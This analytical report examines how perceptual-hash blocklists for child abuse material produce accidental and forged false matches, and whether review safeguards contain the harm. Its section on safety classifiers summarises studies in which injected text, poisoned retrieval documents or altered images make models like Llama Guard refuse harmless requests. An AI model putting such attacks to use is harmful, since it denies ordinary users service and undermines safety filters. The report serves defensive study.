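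Venkatesan and colleagues designed for an adversary who can choose pictures but cannot compute or verify a hash without the key. Users of a blocklist that reveals its matches are more powerful than that adversary because they can verify their guesses.

In tests on about 100 pictures, the final hashes survived rotation by up to two degrees, cropping of up to 10% and heavy compression. The researchers also compared one picture with 150 others and found no collisions, but the collision rate could still be as high as about 2%. They reported no attempts to forge a match and left the formal analysis for later work.

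Venkatesan and colleagues pointed out that a user could replace a broken key, as they would a password, after recomputing the hashes in the database. An AI developer that receives only hashes from NCMEC could not recompute them, so NCMEC would have to hash its library again for every new key. It would also have to do so separately for each company unless they all shared a key, in which case a leak at one company would expose the rest.

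Later designs used other features. Swaminathan, Mao and Wu (2006), in *Robust and secure image hashing*, used the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Nguyen, Weng and Preneel, in *Radon Transform-Based Secure Image Hashing*, used a transform that adds up brightness along lines through the picture, and their keyed hash withstood compression, filtering, noise and moderate geometric changes. *Perceptual Robust Hashing for Color Images with Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) defines a hash as secure if different keys give completely different hashes and an attacker cannot find the key by brute force. That is a sensible minimum, but an attacker who can learn from earlier hashes may not need brute force.

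*Security Analysis of Robust Perceptual Hashing* (2008) considers an attacker who knows the algorithm but not the key, and estimates how much work it would take to find the key. Mao and Wu (2007), in *Unicity Distance of Robust Image Hashing*, examined two then-recent designs and found that an attacker could estimate the key, or something equivalent to it, with high accuracy after several dozen uses. Khelifi and Jiang, in *Analysis of the Security of Perceptual Image Hashing*, studied a scheme that uses different keys at successive stages. They showed that its security depended mainly on the first key and devised a way to estimate that key.

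Mao and Wu discuss randomising the key to avoid reuse. That would suit a system that authenticates one picture at a time, but a blocklist has to compare each upload with entries hashed earlier under the same key. However, a blocklist's users normally see at most whether a picture matched, which reveals much less than the full hash. A blocklist key should therefore last longer than several dozen uses, but these results don't indicate how much longer.

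### What match results can reveal

An attacker can defeat some secret functions using only match results. Many image features, such as the average brightness of a rectangle, are weighted sums of pixel values. A linear sketch is a method that compresses a long list of numbers into a few weighted sums.

Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that no linear sketch can reliably estimate the length of a vector if an attacker chooses the inputs based on earlier answers. The number of queries the attacker needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Keeping the weights secret does not prevent the attack, and neither does making the sketch almost as long as the input. A 2026 survey, *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, still presents this as a limit on linear sketches.

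An attack can succeed with a small number of queries. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied a popular linear sketch that finds the largest entries in a long list. They could defeat the standard version with roughly as many queries as there were numbers in the sketch, while a modified version withstood roughly the square of that. Ignoring constant factors, for a sketch of 1,000 numbers, a thousand queries would defeat the standard version, and the modified version would withstand a million.

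These theorems show that hiding the weights is not enough in general, so a designer needs a specific reason to expect a key to withstand attack. They do not prove that every keyed image hash will fail, because most such hashes round their sums and rounding is not linear.

Adding fresh randomness might help. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash against attackers who could submit pictures but not inspect the function. All three were fairly resistant to attempts to avoid a match when attackers faced realistic limits on queries and visible distortion. The paper attributes this partly to random variation in the hashes and proposes deliberately randomising some bits.

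Flipping hash bits at random seems less useful against forged matches. If the software flipped 2% of PDQ's 256 bits, about five bits of each hash would change. With a match threshold of 30 bits, a forgery with exactly the listed hash would still match, but a genuine copy that was already 28 bits away often would not.

### Hashes with a proven distance test

Cryptographers have also started with a precise question about two inputs, such as whether two strings differ in at most *t* places, and designed a hash whose digests can be used to answer it. Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, call such a hash robust if no attacker with realistic computing power can find two inputs whose digests give the wrong answer. They define four levels of attacker access, which correspond roughly to different kinds of blocklist.

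| What the attacker has | Nearest equivalent for a blocklist |
|---|---|
| No access to the function or its answers | Ordinary users who are not trying to cause errors |
| Match results | A secret function on a server |
| Match results and hashes | A secret function on a server that also returns hashes |
| The full description of the function | A public function such as PDQ, or one on users' devices |

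Boyle and colleagues proved that a hash that is almost always right at the first level is also secure at the second, provided the question has a definite answer for every pair of inputs. Because the match results are nearly always correct, an attacker learns nothing about the function from them beyond what could be worked out from the inputs. If one-way functions exist, encrypting the digests with a secret key extends the protection to the third level.

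This is the closest equivalent to the PRF repair for Bloom filters, but it requires a hash that is already almost always right about any pair chosen in advance. PhotoDNA and PDQ do not meet that condition. The argument also fails if either answer is acceptable over some range of distances, because answers within that range can reveal how the function works. Image matching arguably has such a range, since nobody can say exactly how much editing turns one picture into another.

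*Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2021) gave the first robust hash for an exact limit on differing bits. The hash relied on a new cryptographic assumption. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) replaced it with the standard assumption that certain lattice problems are hard to solve.

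*Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, by Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, describes a simpler design with two-part digests. An error-correcting code uses the first parts to produce a short list of possible small differences between the two inputs. The second parts show whether any of them is the real difference. For 10110100 and 10110110, the list would include 00000010, and the second parts would confirm it. If the inputs differ in too many places, no listed difference should pass this check. The robust version uses a collision-resistant hash for the second part, so it is secure even against an attacker who has the full description of the function.

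None of these designs would fix PDQ, because the error happens when the software gives different pictures similar hashes. Comparing two complete PDQ hashes already gives the exact distance between them, so a property-preserving hash of the PDQ hashes would reproduce the error. A design could prevent it only if its guarantee covered the pictures themselves.

### A hash of the pixels

*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) presents a hash that works directly on pixel values. The ℓ1 distance between two pictures is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding pixel values. If four pixels go from (2, 1, 0, 4) to (3, 0, 1, 4), the increases add up to 2, the decreases add up to 1, and the distance is 3. The construction sets separate limits on the total increase and the total decrease, and the two limits add up to *t*.

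The software assigns each pixel value *xᵢ* a different random number *aᵢ* and encodes the picture as the polynomial

σ(z) = (1 − a₁z)^x₁ · (1 − a₂z)^x₂ · … · (1 − aₙz)^xₙ.

The digest consists of the first t + 1 coefficients, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime *p* larger than *n*. When the software divides one picture's polynomial by another's, the factors for unchanged values cancel. If the remaining changes are small enough, the software can recover their total size from the digests.

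Two pictures within the limits always match, even if an attacker who knows the whole function chose them, which protects against missed matches. Asghar and colleagues do not prove the same protection against false matches. They conjecture that two pictures beyond the limits match with probability of about p^(−δ), where δ is a safety margin set by the designer. With a margin of 3 and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is less than 1 in 2⁵¹. Simulations on very small inputs supported the estimate, but it applies only to pictures chosen without regard to the function. The researchers say that someone who knows the function may be able to find two pictures beyond the limits that match, although doing so by brute force would take a great deal of computation.

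It is also slow. Comparing two greyscale 28-by-28-pixel pictures took 0.08 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. For colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, Asghar and colleagues divided each picture into 1,000 blocks and set limits that allowed roughly a 1% change. One comparison then took about 13 seconds. At that speed, checking one upload against a list the size of the one Concentrix audited would take about 80 days. Many processors could share the work, but a service that receives millions of pictures could not realistically use this method.

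The hash is also more than twice the size of the picture. At that setting, the paper's formula gives a digest of about 2,800 bits for each block, which contains only 1,200 bits of pixel data. The paper reports compression to about a fifth of the original size, but for much stricter limits.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two pictures look alike. Asghar and colleagues found no false matches among 9,459 photographs with the limit *t* set as high as 325,000. But by their measurements, *t* would have to be about 3.5 million to recognise a typical photograph after someone halves its brightness. At 2 million, they report only that fewer than 2% of pairs match. Even a rate of 0.1% per pair would give each upload about 540 false matches on a list of 538,922 entries.

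The researchers acknowledge that anyone with a digest can test whether a given picture is close to the original, and that they have no proof the digest hides the original. When two pictures match, someone who has one of them and the random numbers may be able to reconstruct the other. This probably matters little on a server, where a matching upload is already almost the same picture. Testing guesses against a stolen list is a more serious risk.

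### Secrecy as a substitute

Without a suitable keyed hash, operators rely on keeping other things secret, such as the algorithm. A forger must then obtain or reconstruct the algorithm before attacking, and a licence can forbid organisations that have it from sharing it. These restrictions probably deter casual attackers, and PhotoDNA was in use for about 17 years before anyone published a mathematical description of it.

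Deryck and colleagues published a description of PhotoDNA's algorithm in March 2026. Their function gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large database of test images. It showed that the hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. The researchers could also recover the rough shapes of a picture from its hash, which the designer had claimed was impossible. Anyone can read their description without signing a licence. An operator can replace a leaked key and keep the same algorithm, but replacing a leaked algorithm means designing a new one. Keeping the algorithm secret may delay attacks, but an operator shouldn't count on it staying secret.

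Keeping the list secret is more useful, because a forger needs a target. For CSAM, the law also deters people from obtaining a listed picture and computing its hash. But match results can reveal the list's entries as well as the hash function. Holmgren and colleagues' lower bound relies on the fact that someone who has a string exactly at the distance limit from a listed string can use an accurate test to reconstruct the listed one in at most *n* comparisons, where *n* is the string's length in bits. Keeping the list secret also doesn't prevent unaltered pictures from matching by accident.

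Matching only on the server keeps attackers from copying the list or any secret function, so they must query the service to test guesses that depend on either. With PDQ, attackers can still compute hashes privately, so the protection depends on keeping the list secret. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* similarly warns of "oracle attacks" on tools that detect hidden watermarks, in which an attacker learns from the detector's answers. It recommends safeguards such as unique keys before a company opens a detector to the public.

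### Matching encrypted hashes

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) uses it to look up pictures in a registry of AI-generated images. A neural network turns each picture into a 96-bit perceptual hash. The system encrypts the hash and calculates its distance from the encrypted hashes in the registry. Several organisations must cooperate to decrypt the result, so none of them can read the registry alone.

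Singhi and colleagues consider an adversary who can eavesdrop on or manipulate any data within reach, but has only realistic computing power. They argue that forged matches are impossible in their system because the adversary cannot obtain the registered hashes, even after a data leak. This claim is too strong, because anyone who has a registered picture and the hash function can compute the picture's hash, and many AI-generated images are public. Encrypted matching also gives the same answer as unencrypted matching, so it doesn't remove any collisions in the underlying hash.

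The system's second defence is to train the neural network on adversarial examples so that small changes to a picture affect its hash less. Singhi and colleagues say that this makes both forged and missed matches extremely difficult, even for someone with the whole network. This defence deals with the hash itself, so it is more relevant to collisions than the encryption is. However, Singhi and colleagues calculate the false-positive rate assuming that the 96 bits are independent. NeuralHash also has 96 bits, but on celebrity faces it performed like a hash of about 31 bits. Singhi and colleagues remove correlations between the features before making the hash, which should help, but uncorrelated features can still depend on each other in other ways.

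### A public test

The question will remain open until somebody publishes a keyed perceptual hash and lets outsiders attack it on a realistic list. For this test, the designers would disclose the algorithm, keep the key on a server and fill the blocklist with about half a million harmless pictures. Attackers would know some of the listed pictures and could submit unlimited pictures of their own, choosing each one after seeing whether the previous ones matched. The organisers would record how often forged pictures matched as the number of queries grew, and compare that with the rate for unaltered pictures.

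The organisers would need to check about three million unlisted pictures without a false match to show with reasonable confidence that the ordinary false-positive rate was below one in a million. Venkatesan and colleagues compared one picture with 150 others, and Asghar and colleagues used fewer than 10,000 photographs. The organisers would also have to measure how many resized, compressed and cropped copies the hash still matched, because a hash that matched only identical files could easily pass the rest of the test.

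## What probing does to the share of content blocked

Probing helps an attacker find pictures that a blocklist wrongly matches, but it doesn't make the blocklist more likely to match other people's pictures. The amount of blocked content can still rise, because the attacker's uploads count towards it. Other people are harmed only if the attacker's pictures reach them.

### Four different rates

A claim that a blocklist is wrong 1% of the time could refer to any of four figures.

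| Name | What it measures | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rate | Share of ordinary users' unlisted items that match | More entries or a looser threshold |
| Attacker's rate | Share of the attacker's own unlisted items that match | Probing, or forging matches privately |
| Victim's rate | Share of one person's innocent items that match | The attacker's items reaching that person |
| False share | Share of all flags that are wrong | More false matches of any kind, or fewer genuine ones |

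As with a Bloom filter, an attacker who finds one photograph that falsely matches can submit it repeatedly and push the false-match rate for their own uploads towards 100%. The rate for other users doesn't change, because the blocklist, the threshold and the hashes of their photographs stay the same. An operator that counts all uploads together would see more false matches per upload and might wrongly conclude that the hash function was failing for everyone.

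An attacker can raise the ordinary rate only by changing the blocklist or provoking the operator into changing it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that someone could add inappropriate content to a hash database, and suggests access controls and logging as safeguards. Doubling the ordinary rate of a perceptual-hash list with a million entries would take about a million more typical entries. A picture with a very common layout, such as a small object on a plain background, would probably raise the rate more than a typical entry.

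The victim's rate depends on how many of the attacker's pictures the victim uses. If *p* is the ordinary rate, *a* is the match rate of the attacker's pictures, and *s* is the share of the victim's pictures that came from the attacker, the victim's rate is

v = (1 − s)p + sa.

If *s* is zero, the victim's rate is just the ordinary rate, however well the attacker's probing has gone.

### One day's traffic

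Suppose a service screens 10 million pictures a day against a list of one million entries. A hundred of the pictures are copies of listed ones, and the service catches them all. For the hash, take PhotoDNA as it performed on celebrity faces in the tests by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, with an effective length of 34.2 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29.2 bits at 175. An unlisted picture then matches with probability

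p ≈ 1,000,000 / 2^34.2 ≈ 0.005%, or 1,000,000 / 2^29.2 ≈ 0.16%.

That gives about 500 false matches a day at the stricter threshold and about 16,200 at the looser one. The next table covers shorter and longer lists.

| Entries on the list | False matches a day, 34.2 bits | False share | False matches a day, 29.2 bits | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 51 | 34% | 1,600 | 94% |
| 1 million | 507 | 84% | 16,200 | 99.4% |
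| 10 million | 5,070 | 98% | 161,000 | 99.9% |

These figures are calculated as if every upload were a celebrity portrait, so they are probably too high for ordinary traffic. The table also keeps the number of genuine copies at 100, although a longer blocklist would match more. Even so, a service can have an ordinary false-positive rate of one in 20,000 and still be wrong about most of what it flags.

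An attacker who uploads 1,000 forged pictures a day, 90% of which match, would add 900 flags a day. With the million-entry list and the stricter threshold, the service's daily flags would rise from 607 to 1,507 and the blocked-content rate from 0.006% to 0.015%. At the looser threshold, flags would rise from about 16,300 to 17,200, an increase of less than 6% that an operator could easily miss. The ordinary rate does not change in either case.

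The change can be much larger for a single victim. Someone who uploads 200 pictures a month would expect a false match about once in eight years at the stricter threshold. If one of the 200 is a forged picture that matches, the victim's false-match rate for that month is about 0.5%, roughly a hundred times the ordinary rate, and the service is certain to flag them.

One forged picture that people like to share could cause far more wrong blocks than a thousand obscure ones uploaded from private accounts. If 10,000 people upload copies of it in one day, the service's flags rise from 607 to 10,607.

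### Amazon's scan of its training data

The best public figures from a working AI system come from Amazon, which scanned billions of publicly available items in 2025 before training its models. The scan flagged 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM, which Amazon removed from the training data and reported to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them and judged the other 1,093,671 (99.60% of those flagged) to be false positives. Amazon had retracted the false reports by 22 April 2026, when it gave these figures in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley (Amazon 2026).

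Nothing suggests that an attacker caused the errors. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the company intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon preferred to flag too much rather than miss something.

Amazon hasn't published the exact number of items it scanned, so outsiders can only estimate the ordinary false-positive rate. The scan wrongly flagged about one item in 1,800 if the total was 2 billion, or about one in 9,100 if it was 10 billion. Both estimates fall between the two rates in the traffic example, but this may be a coincidence, because Amazon hasn't disclosed its hash function or the length of its list.

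Even at these low rates, there were 250 false flags for every genuine one, because genuine matches were rarer still. If Amazon scanned 10 billion items, the 4,376 genuine matches were about one in 2.3 million. A filter that wrongly flagged only one item in a million would have produced 10,000 false flags, and about 70% of all its flags would still have been wrong. For half the flags to be right, the ordinary rate has to be as low as the share of items that the filter correctly flags. To reach that point, Amazon would have needed to cut its false flags by a factor of 250, however many items it scanned.

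These errors mostly burdened NCMEC. Amazon lost at most about 0.05% of the data it scanned, assuming it scanned at least 2 billion items, and a loss that small is unlikely to matter to a model. But reports from Amazon's AI division rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that those reports contained neither the reported file nor its hash. It had learned only in January 2026 that many of them were false.

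Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, but news coverage treated them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. If the false share was the same in those months as over the whole year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports were about CSAM.

An attack could easily have gone unnoticed among so many errors. Ten thousand forged pictures on public web pages would have added less than 1% to Amazon's false flags. If Amazon had first reduced its false flags to the number of genuine ones, the same pictures would have more than tripled the false flags and raised their share of all flags from 50% to 77%. A stricter threshold therefore makes an attack easier to notice, though it may not stop the forged pictures from matching. Amazon has since improved its detection and reports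 a substantial fall in false positives, but has not published a new rate.

### What a looser threshold does

An operator may loosen its matching threshold or add altered copies to the list to catch people who alter listed pictures to avoid a match. Both changes raise the rate at which innocent content matches by accident, so an attacker can indirectly cause more false matches without ever forging one.

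Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, measured this effect for several hash functions. After removing duplicates and pictures with faces from ImageNet, a public image collection, they had about 1.18 million pictures. They used 100,000 as a stand-in blocklist, checked 500,000 others against it, and repeated the test ten times with different samples. They then applied the resulting rates to the 4.5 billion images people shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017.

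The table gives their estimates for PDQ. The last column is based on their assumption that one image in 10,000 is illegal, or 450,000 a day, and on the further assumption that the filter catches all of them.

| PDQ threshold | Images wrongly flagged each day | Share of all images | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | about 1 million | 0.02% | about 70% |
| 85 | about 130 million | 2.9% | 99.7% |
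| 90 | about 1.6 billion | 36% | 99.97% |

Even the strictest of these settings is more than twice the threshold that PDQ's designers recommend, but the table does show how suddenly false matches increase. Raising the threshold from 70 to 85 multiplies false matches by about 130, and raising it another five bits multiplies them by 12.

Imperial College London's press summary confused the share of images wrongly flagged with the share of detections that are false. Ralton, in *Proposed mechanisms to detect illegal content can be easily evaded, study finds*, wrote that one in every three detections would be a false positive, with over a billion images wrongly flagged each day. By the paper's figures, about one in three of all images would be wrongly flagged, and nearly every detection would be false. The press version can't be right, because if the estimated 1.6 billion false flags a day were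 only a third of detections, there would be 4.8 billion detections a day, more than the number of images in the example.

The false share also depends heavily on how common illegal images are. When Jain and colleagues assumed one illegal image in 10 million instead of one in 10,000, the estimated number of wrongly flagged images hardly changed. But the number of illegal images would fall to only 450 a day, so at a threshold of 70 the false share would rise from about 70% to more than 99.9%. A false share measured on one service is therefore a poor guide to another, even if both use the same hash and threshold.

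They also confirmed that longer lists produce more false matches. At a threshold of 70, a list of 500,000 entries wrongly matched 0.11% of images, about five times the rate for a list of 100,000.

While removing duplicates from ImageNet, Jain and colleagues inspected pairs of pictures with similar PDQ hashes and judged whether each pair showed the same picture. Of 1,404 matches at distances from 2 to 54, 65 (about 5%) were false. Between 56 and 66, 691 of 842 (82%) were false. In samples of pairs at larger distances, 93% were false at 68 and 96% at 70. PDQ matches thus went from mostly right to mostly wrong over a small range of distances, even though nobody had altered the pictures to cause a match. The exact turning point would be different in a collection with more or fewer duplicates.

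### Attacks on safety classifiers

Researchers have measured deliberate false positives more thoroughly for AI safety classifiers, which use a model to judge whether content is harmful, than for hash blocklists. Classifiers have no list of forbidden items, so the results don't carry over directly to blocklists. The results do show that an attack's success depends heavily on getting the attacker's material into someone else's requests.

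In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025, first released in 2024) tested attacks that add a short piece of text to a victim's requests. An attacker might do this by tampering with the victim's software or by tricking the victim into using a doctored template. The researchers used harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems, and scored the attack on different requests from those they had used to develop it.

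An attacker with a copy of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, could make it block more than 97% of harmless requests in the best settings. When the added text landed at a random place in the request, this fell to 82% to 84%. An attacker without access to the model's internal values could get 51% to 87% of harmless requests blocked. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack got only 12% to 16% blocked. Zhang and colleagues say the attack was less effective on GPT-4o because it reasons step by step, which is doubtful because GPT-4o is not a dedicated reasoning model. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

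All of these rates apply only to people whose requests contain the attacker's text, and everyone else's requests pass as usual. To raise the refusal rate for everyone, Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune the model itself on a few misleading examples. GPT-3.5 then refused 57% of harmless requests, while GPT-4o refused about 2%. Fine-tuning is the closest equivalent to adding entries to a blocklist, and it needs much more access than probing does.

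Defending against the attack could also hurt ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences, and both made the attack less successful. But when nobody was attacking, the defended classifiers caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, a higher rate than without the defences.

Later studies looked at attackers who don't need to touch the victim's software. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes planting text in the documents that a chatbot searches for answers, so that the chatbot refuses particular questions. This attack is a closer match to the risk from crawled web pages, because the victim only has to ask an ordinary question.

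The nearest comparison for pictures is *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which altered harmless everyday photographs in ways that were hard to see and tested them on four classifiers that screen pictures and text together. The attacker did not know what the victim would ask about the picture. The classifiers blocked about 70% to 86% of the altered pictures, compared with 0% to 0.4% of the originals. Ordinary image compression lowered the attack's success rate against one classifier from 78% to 71%.

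The very low rate for the originals understates how often these classifiers block ordinary content. As *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out about this kind of test, the researchers had first removed pictures that the classifier flagged as unsafe and replaced questions that caused false alarms. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the attack, but it excludes most of the ordinary errors from the count.

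Shi and colleagues needed access to the full model to make their pictures, and fewer than 4% of the pictures made to fool one classifier also fooled another. Forged PhotoDNA matches should work across services much better, but an attacker who targets an open classifier can download it and study it freely, and doesn't need a secret hash.

### What probing costs

In the traffic example, someone probing with ordinary face photographs would need about 20,000 uploads on average to find one false match at the stricter threshold. If the service limited each account to 200 uploads a day, that would take one account about 100 days. At the looser threshold, it would take about 620 uploads, or roughly three days. Loosening the threshold therefore makes probing faster as well as raising the ordinary rate of false matches.

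Rate limits slow down every attempt, but bans apply only after a match. The thousands of uploads that don't match take only the attacker's time, and may look like ordinary heavy use. If the service bans the account after each match, the attacker needs a new account to submit the picture again. Finding 100 false matches at the stricter threshold would then take about 2 million uploads and 100 accounts. Bans are a greater risk to a business that sends its customers' uploads through a single account, because one customer's probing could get that account banned.

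An attacker also risks being reported, because US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM that they discover. After a match, the attacker's details can go to NCMEC and possibly to the police. That should discourage anyone using an account in their own name, but it is less of a deterrent to someone using a stolen account, whose owner may be reported instead. If a reviewer recognises the picture as harmless before the company acts, the attacker may escape both penalties.

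These obstacles matter only to attackers who need to learn from the service whether a picture matched. Someone who already knows a listed hash can forge a matching picture privately, as Deryck and colleagues did, then put it on a public web page and wait for a crawler to collect it. This puts no account at risk and avoids rate limits on uploads. The attacker wouldn't learn whether the picture had matched, but may not need to know.

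Probing a classifier is usually less risky than probing a CSAM list, since a refused request about an everyday subject is unlikely to lead to a police report. This may partly explain why researchers have published many more measurements for classifiers.

No AI developer appears to have published measurements of a deployed blocklist under attack. Citizen Lab's WeChat experiment came close, but it tested a messaging service and measured an attacker's rate on only 20 pictures. Amazon's figures cover a real AI system, but they give a false share with no known attacker. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a forged match can look like an ordinary mistake. Developers could make attacks easier to recognise by publishing how many items they screened, flagged and confirmed, and by counting repeated matches of the same picture separately.

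## Whether review and second checks contain the damage

Most false matches harm nobody if someone looks at the flagged picture before the company acts on it. Some companies do this, but others block, ban or report automatically, so a user can lose an account or be arrested because of a false match before anyone at the company has opened the file.

### The operators' case

*Separating fact from fiction* (Sexton, 2026) defends detection on behalf of the Internet Watch Foundation, whose list many companies use. Sexton, the foundation's chief technology officer, compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but cover the gaps when stacked. Matching known material is one slice, and human review is another. Sexton accepts that detection needs human oversight and "robust redress mechanisms for false positives", but argues that platforms cannot tackle abuse on an industrial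 scale with human moderators alone. Every missed re-upload also harms the child in the picture again.

The Swiss cheese comparison works only if the checks fail in different cases. Sexton also writes that if a picture's hash is in the database, the picture shows a child being abused. That is nearly true when the hash is exact and the list is correct, but not for PhotoDNA, which matched pictures of different celebrities to each other.

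Prokos and colleagues, who forged matches for PhotoDNA and PDQ, accept that human review makes such attacks less effective when the server can already see users' files. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, from PhotoDNA's developer, Microsoft, recommends manual review of possible perceptual matches because of collisions and attacks, but warns that it can greatly increase storage costs.

### What each check removes

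The best-documented set of checks is the one Apple planned for iCloud photos and then dropped. Apple (2021) described it in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. Once an account had about 30 NeuralHash matches, Apple's servers could decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. A second perceptual hash would check those copies, and then a person would look at them. Apple would disable the account and report the user only after both checks.

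The table compares these checks with two others, a classifier that examines each match and an appeal by the user.

| Check | Accidental match | Forged match | Wrong entry on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hash | Removes many | Removes many if the forger cannot compute it | No effect |
| Classifier after the match | Removes plainly harmless pictures | Removes many, but forgers can target it too | Removes plainly harmless pictures |
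| 30 matches per account | Removes nearly all | Little effect | Helps users with only a few such pictures |
| Human viewing | Removes nearly all | Removes nearly all | Removes clear mistakes |
| Appeal | Reverses some later | Reverses some later | Reverses some later |

The match count is very effective against accidents. If each of an account's *n* photographs falsely matches with probability *p*, and the matches are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is roughly

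(np)³⁰ · e^(−np) / 30!.

Apple compared 100 million harmless photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher. At that rate, even an account with 5 million photographs would have about a 3-in-100-trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches, which is below Apple's target of one in a trillion.

Requiring 30 matches would still help if the hash performed much worse. At the collision rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for NeuralHash on celebrity faces, a list as long as the one Concentrix audited would wrongly match about one portrait in 3,200. An account with 10,000 such portraits would have about three false matches on average and would almost never reach 30. With 50,000 portraits, the chance of reaching 30 rises to about one in 1,500. The formula also understates the risk for someone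 who takes 30 nearly identical photographs of a scene that happens to match an entry, unless the system counts matches to the same entry only once.

A threshold of 30 matches does little against a deliberate attack, because a forger who can make one matching picture can make 30. It also allows up to 29 genuine matches to pass. An AI developer that screens uploads on its own servers would have a legal problem as well. US companies must report apparent CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it, and the developer would learn of each match immediately, so it could hardly wait for the thirtieth. Apple avoided this problem because its encryption kept it from learning of any match below the threshold.

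Apple added the second hash to catch forgeries. An attacker might extract NeuralHash from a phone, and the technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that Apple's promise of outside verification depended on people being able to do this. The second hash would run only on Apple's servers. If each hash wrongly matched one picture in 36,000 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong for only one picture in 1.3 billion. The real benefit would be smaller, because a picture with a common layout, such as horizontal stripes, could easily falsely match both. PDQ would be a poor second hash because its code is public, so a forger could design a picture to match both hashes.

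An exact hash would be a much stricter second check, but it would reject the altered copies that perceptual hashing is meant to find. A company could still use it to sort matches, acting quickly on exact ones and having staff review the rest first.

A classifier that examines only pictures that match the hash list can clear a falsely matched picture of a coffee mug or a bee. Unlike the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic run alongside their hash lists, it cannot add flags. But each time it wrongly clears a picture, it lets abuse material through.

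Human viewing is the only check before action that deals well with all three kinds of error. Apple's reviewers would have judged whether the user's picture was CSAM without comparing it to the listed one, so they could also have caught an innocent picture that was listed by mistake. A second hash cannot catch that mistake, because the user's picture really is the listed one. Apple also planned to guard against bad entries by using only hashes that child-safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions had submitted independently. Neither human viewing nor the two-jurisdiction rule is perfect when it is unclear whether someone is 17 or 19.

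### Acting before anyone looks

Review protects users only if it happens before the penalty. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that verification and appeals can take a long time, during which people may lose their accounts, data and reputations. Prokos and colleagues add that companies often ban reported users even when police conclude the match was false.

Attackers can also create more work than reviewers can handle. If each review takes 30 seconds, the 607 daily flags in the earlier traffic example at the stricter threshold take about five hours to review. One laptop that forges a picture every minute could add 1,440 flags a day, or another 12 hours of reviewing. A single forged picture that thousands of people share is easier to manage, because staff can clear it once and let the software clear exact copies. But the software can't safely clear everything with the same perceptual hash,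 since the genuine abuse picture has that hash too.

Many automatic blocks have no reviewer. When a text filter quietly replaces a word in a model's output, the user may not know there is anything to appeal. Such errors are usually minor, but a false report to the police is serious, and companies sometimes send reports without reviewing them first. Amazon, for example, retracted more than a million reports after reviewing them.

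Court records show that suspected CSAM can be reported without human review, although Prokos and colleagues write that US law requires companies to examine it manually first. In *United States v. Johnson* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Google's software sent NCMEC 19 reports that no person had reviewed, and NCMEC's computers forwarded them without human review. The first person known to have opened any of the files was a police detective.

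The clearest account of harm to a user comes from *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc.*, a February 2025 ruling by the Middle District of Florida. William Lawshe kept legal adult pornography in Verizon's cloud storage. Two of the pictures matched hashes on a list that Verizon and its contractor Synchronoss used. NCMEC had labelled one entry "apparent" CSAM, meaning the picture clearly shows a child, and the other "unconfirmed", meaning the person's age is uncertain. According to Lawshe, Synchronoss reported both pictures without anyone looking at them. Police arrested him after the second report.

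Lawshe says that anyone who glanced at the pictures would have seen adults, but the second report stated that Synchronoss had viewed the whole file and that the file showed a prepubescent child. The court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage of the case. It dismissed the claims over the "apparent" match because the law required Synchronoss to report that match and protects companies that make required reports. It let the claims over the "unconfirmed" match go ahead.

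Lawshe describes an error in the list rather than the hash, so a second hash or a keyed hash would also have matched. Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have prevented both reports. A brief look at the pictures would also have prevented them, if Lawshe is right about what the pictures show.

Each organisation in such a case can assume that another will check. The Middle District of Florida cites testimony from an earlier case that two NCMEC analysts must agree before a file goes on the list. According to the same testimony, NCMEC does not consider its labels definitive and relies on the police to make their own assessment. Verizon and Synchronoss allegedly treated a label as enough reason to file a report.

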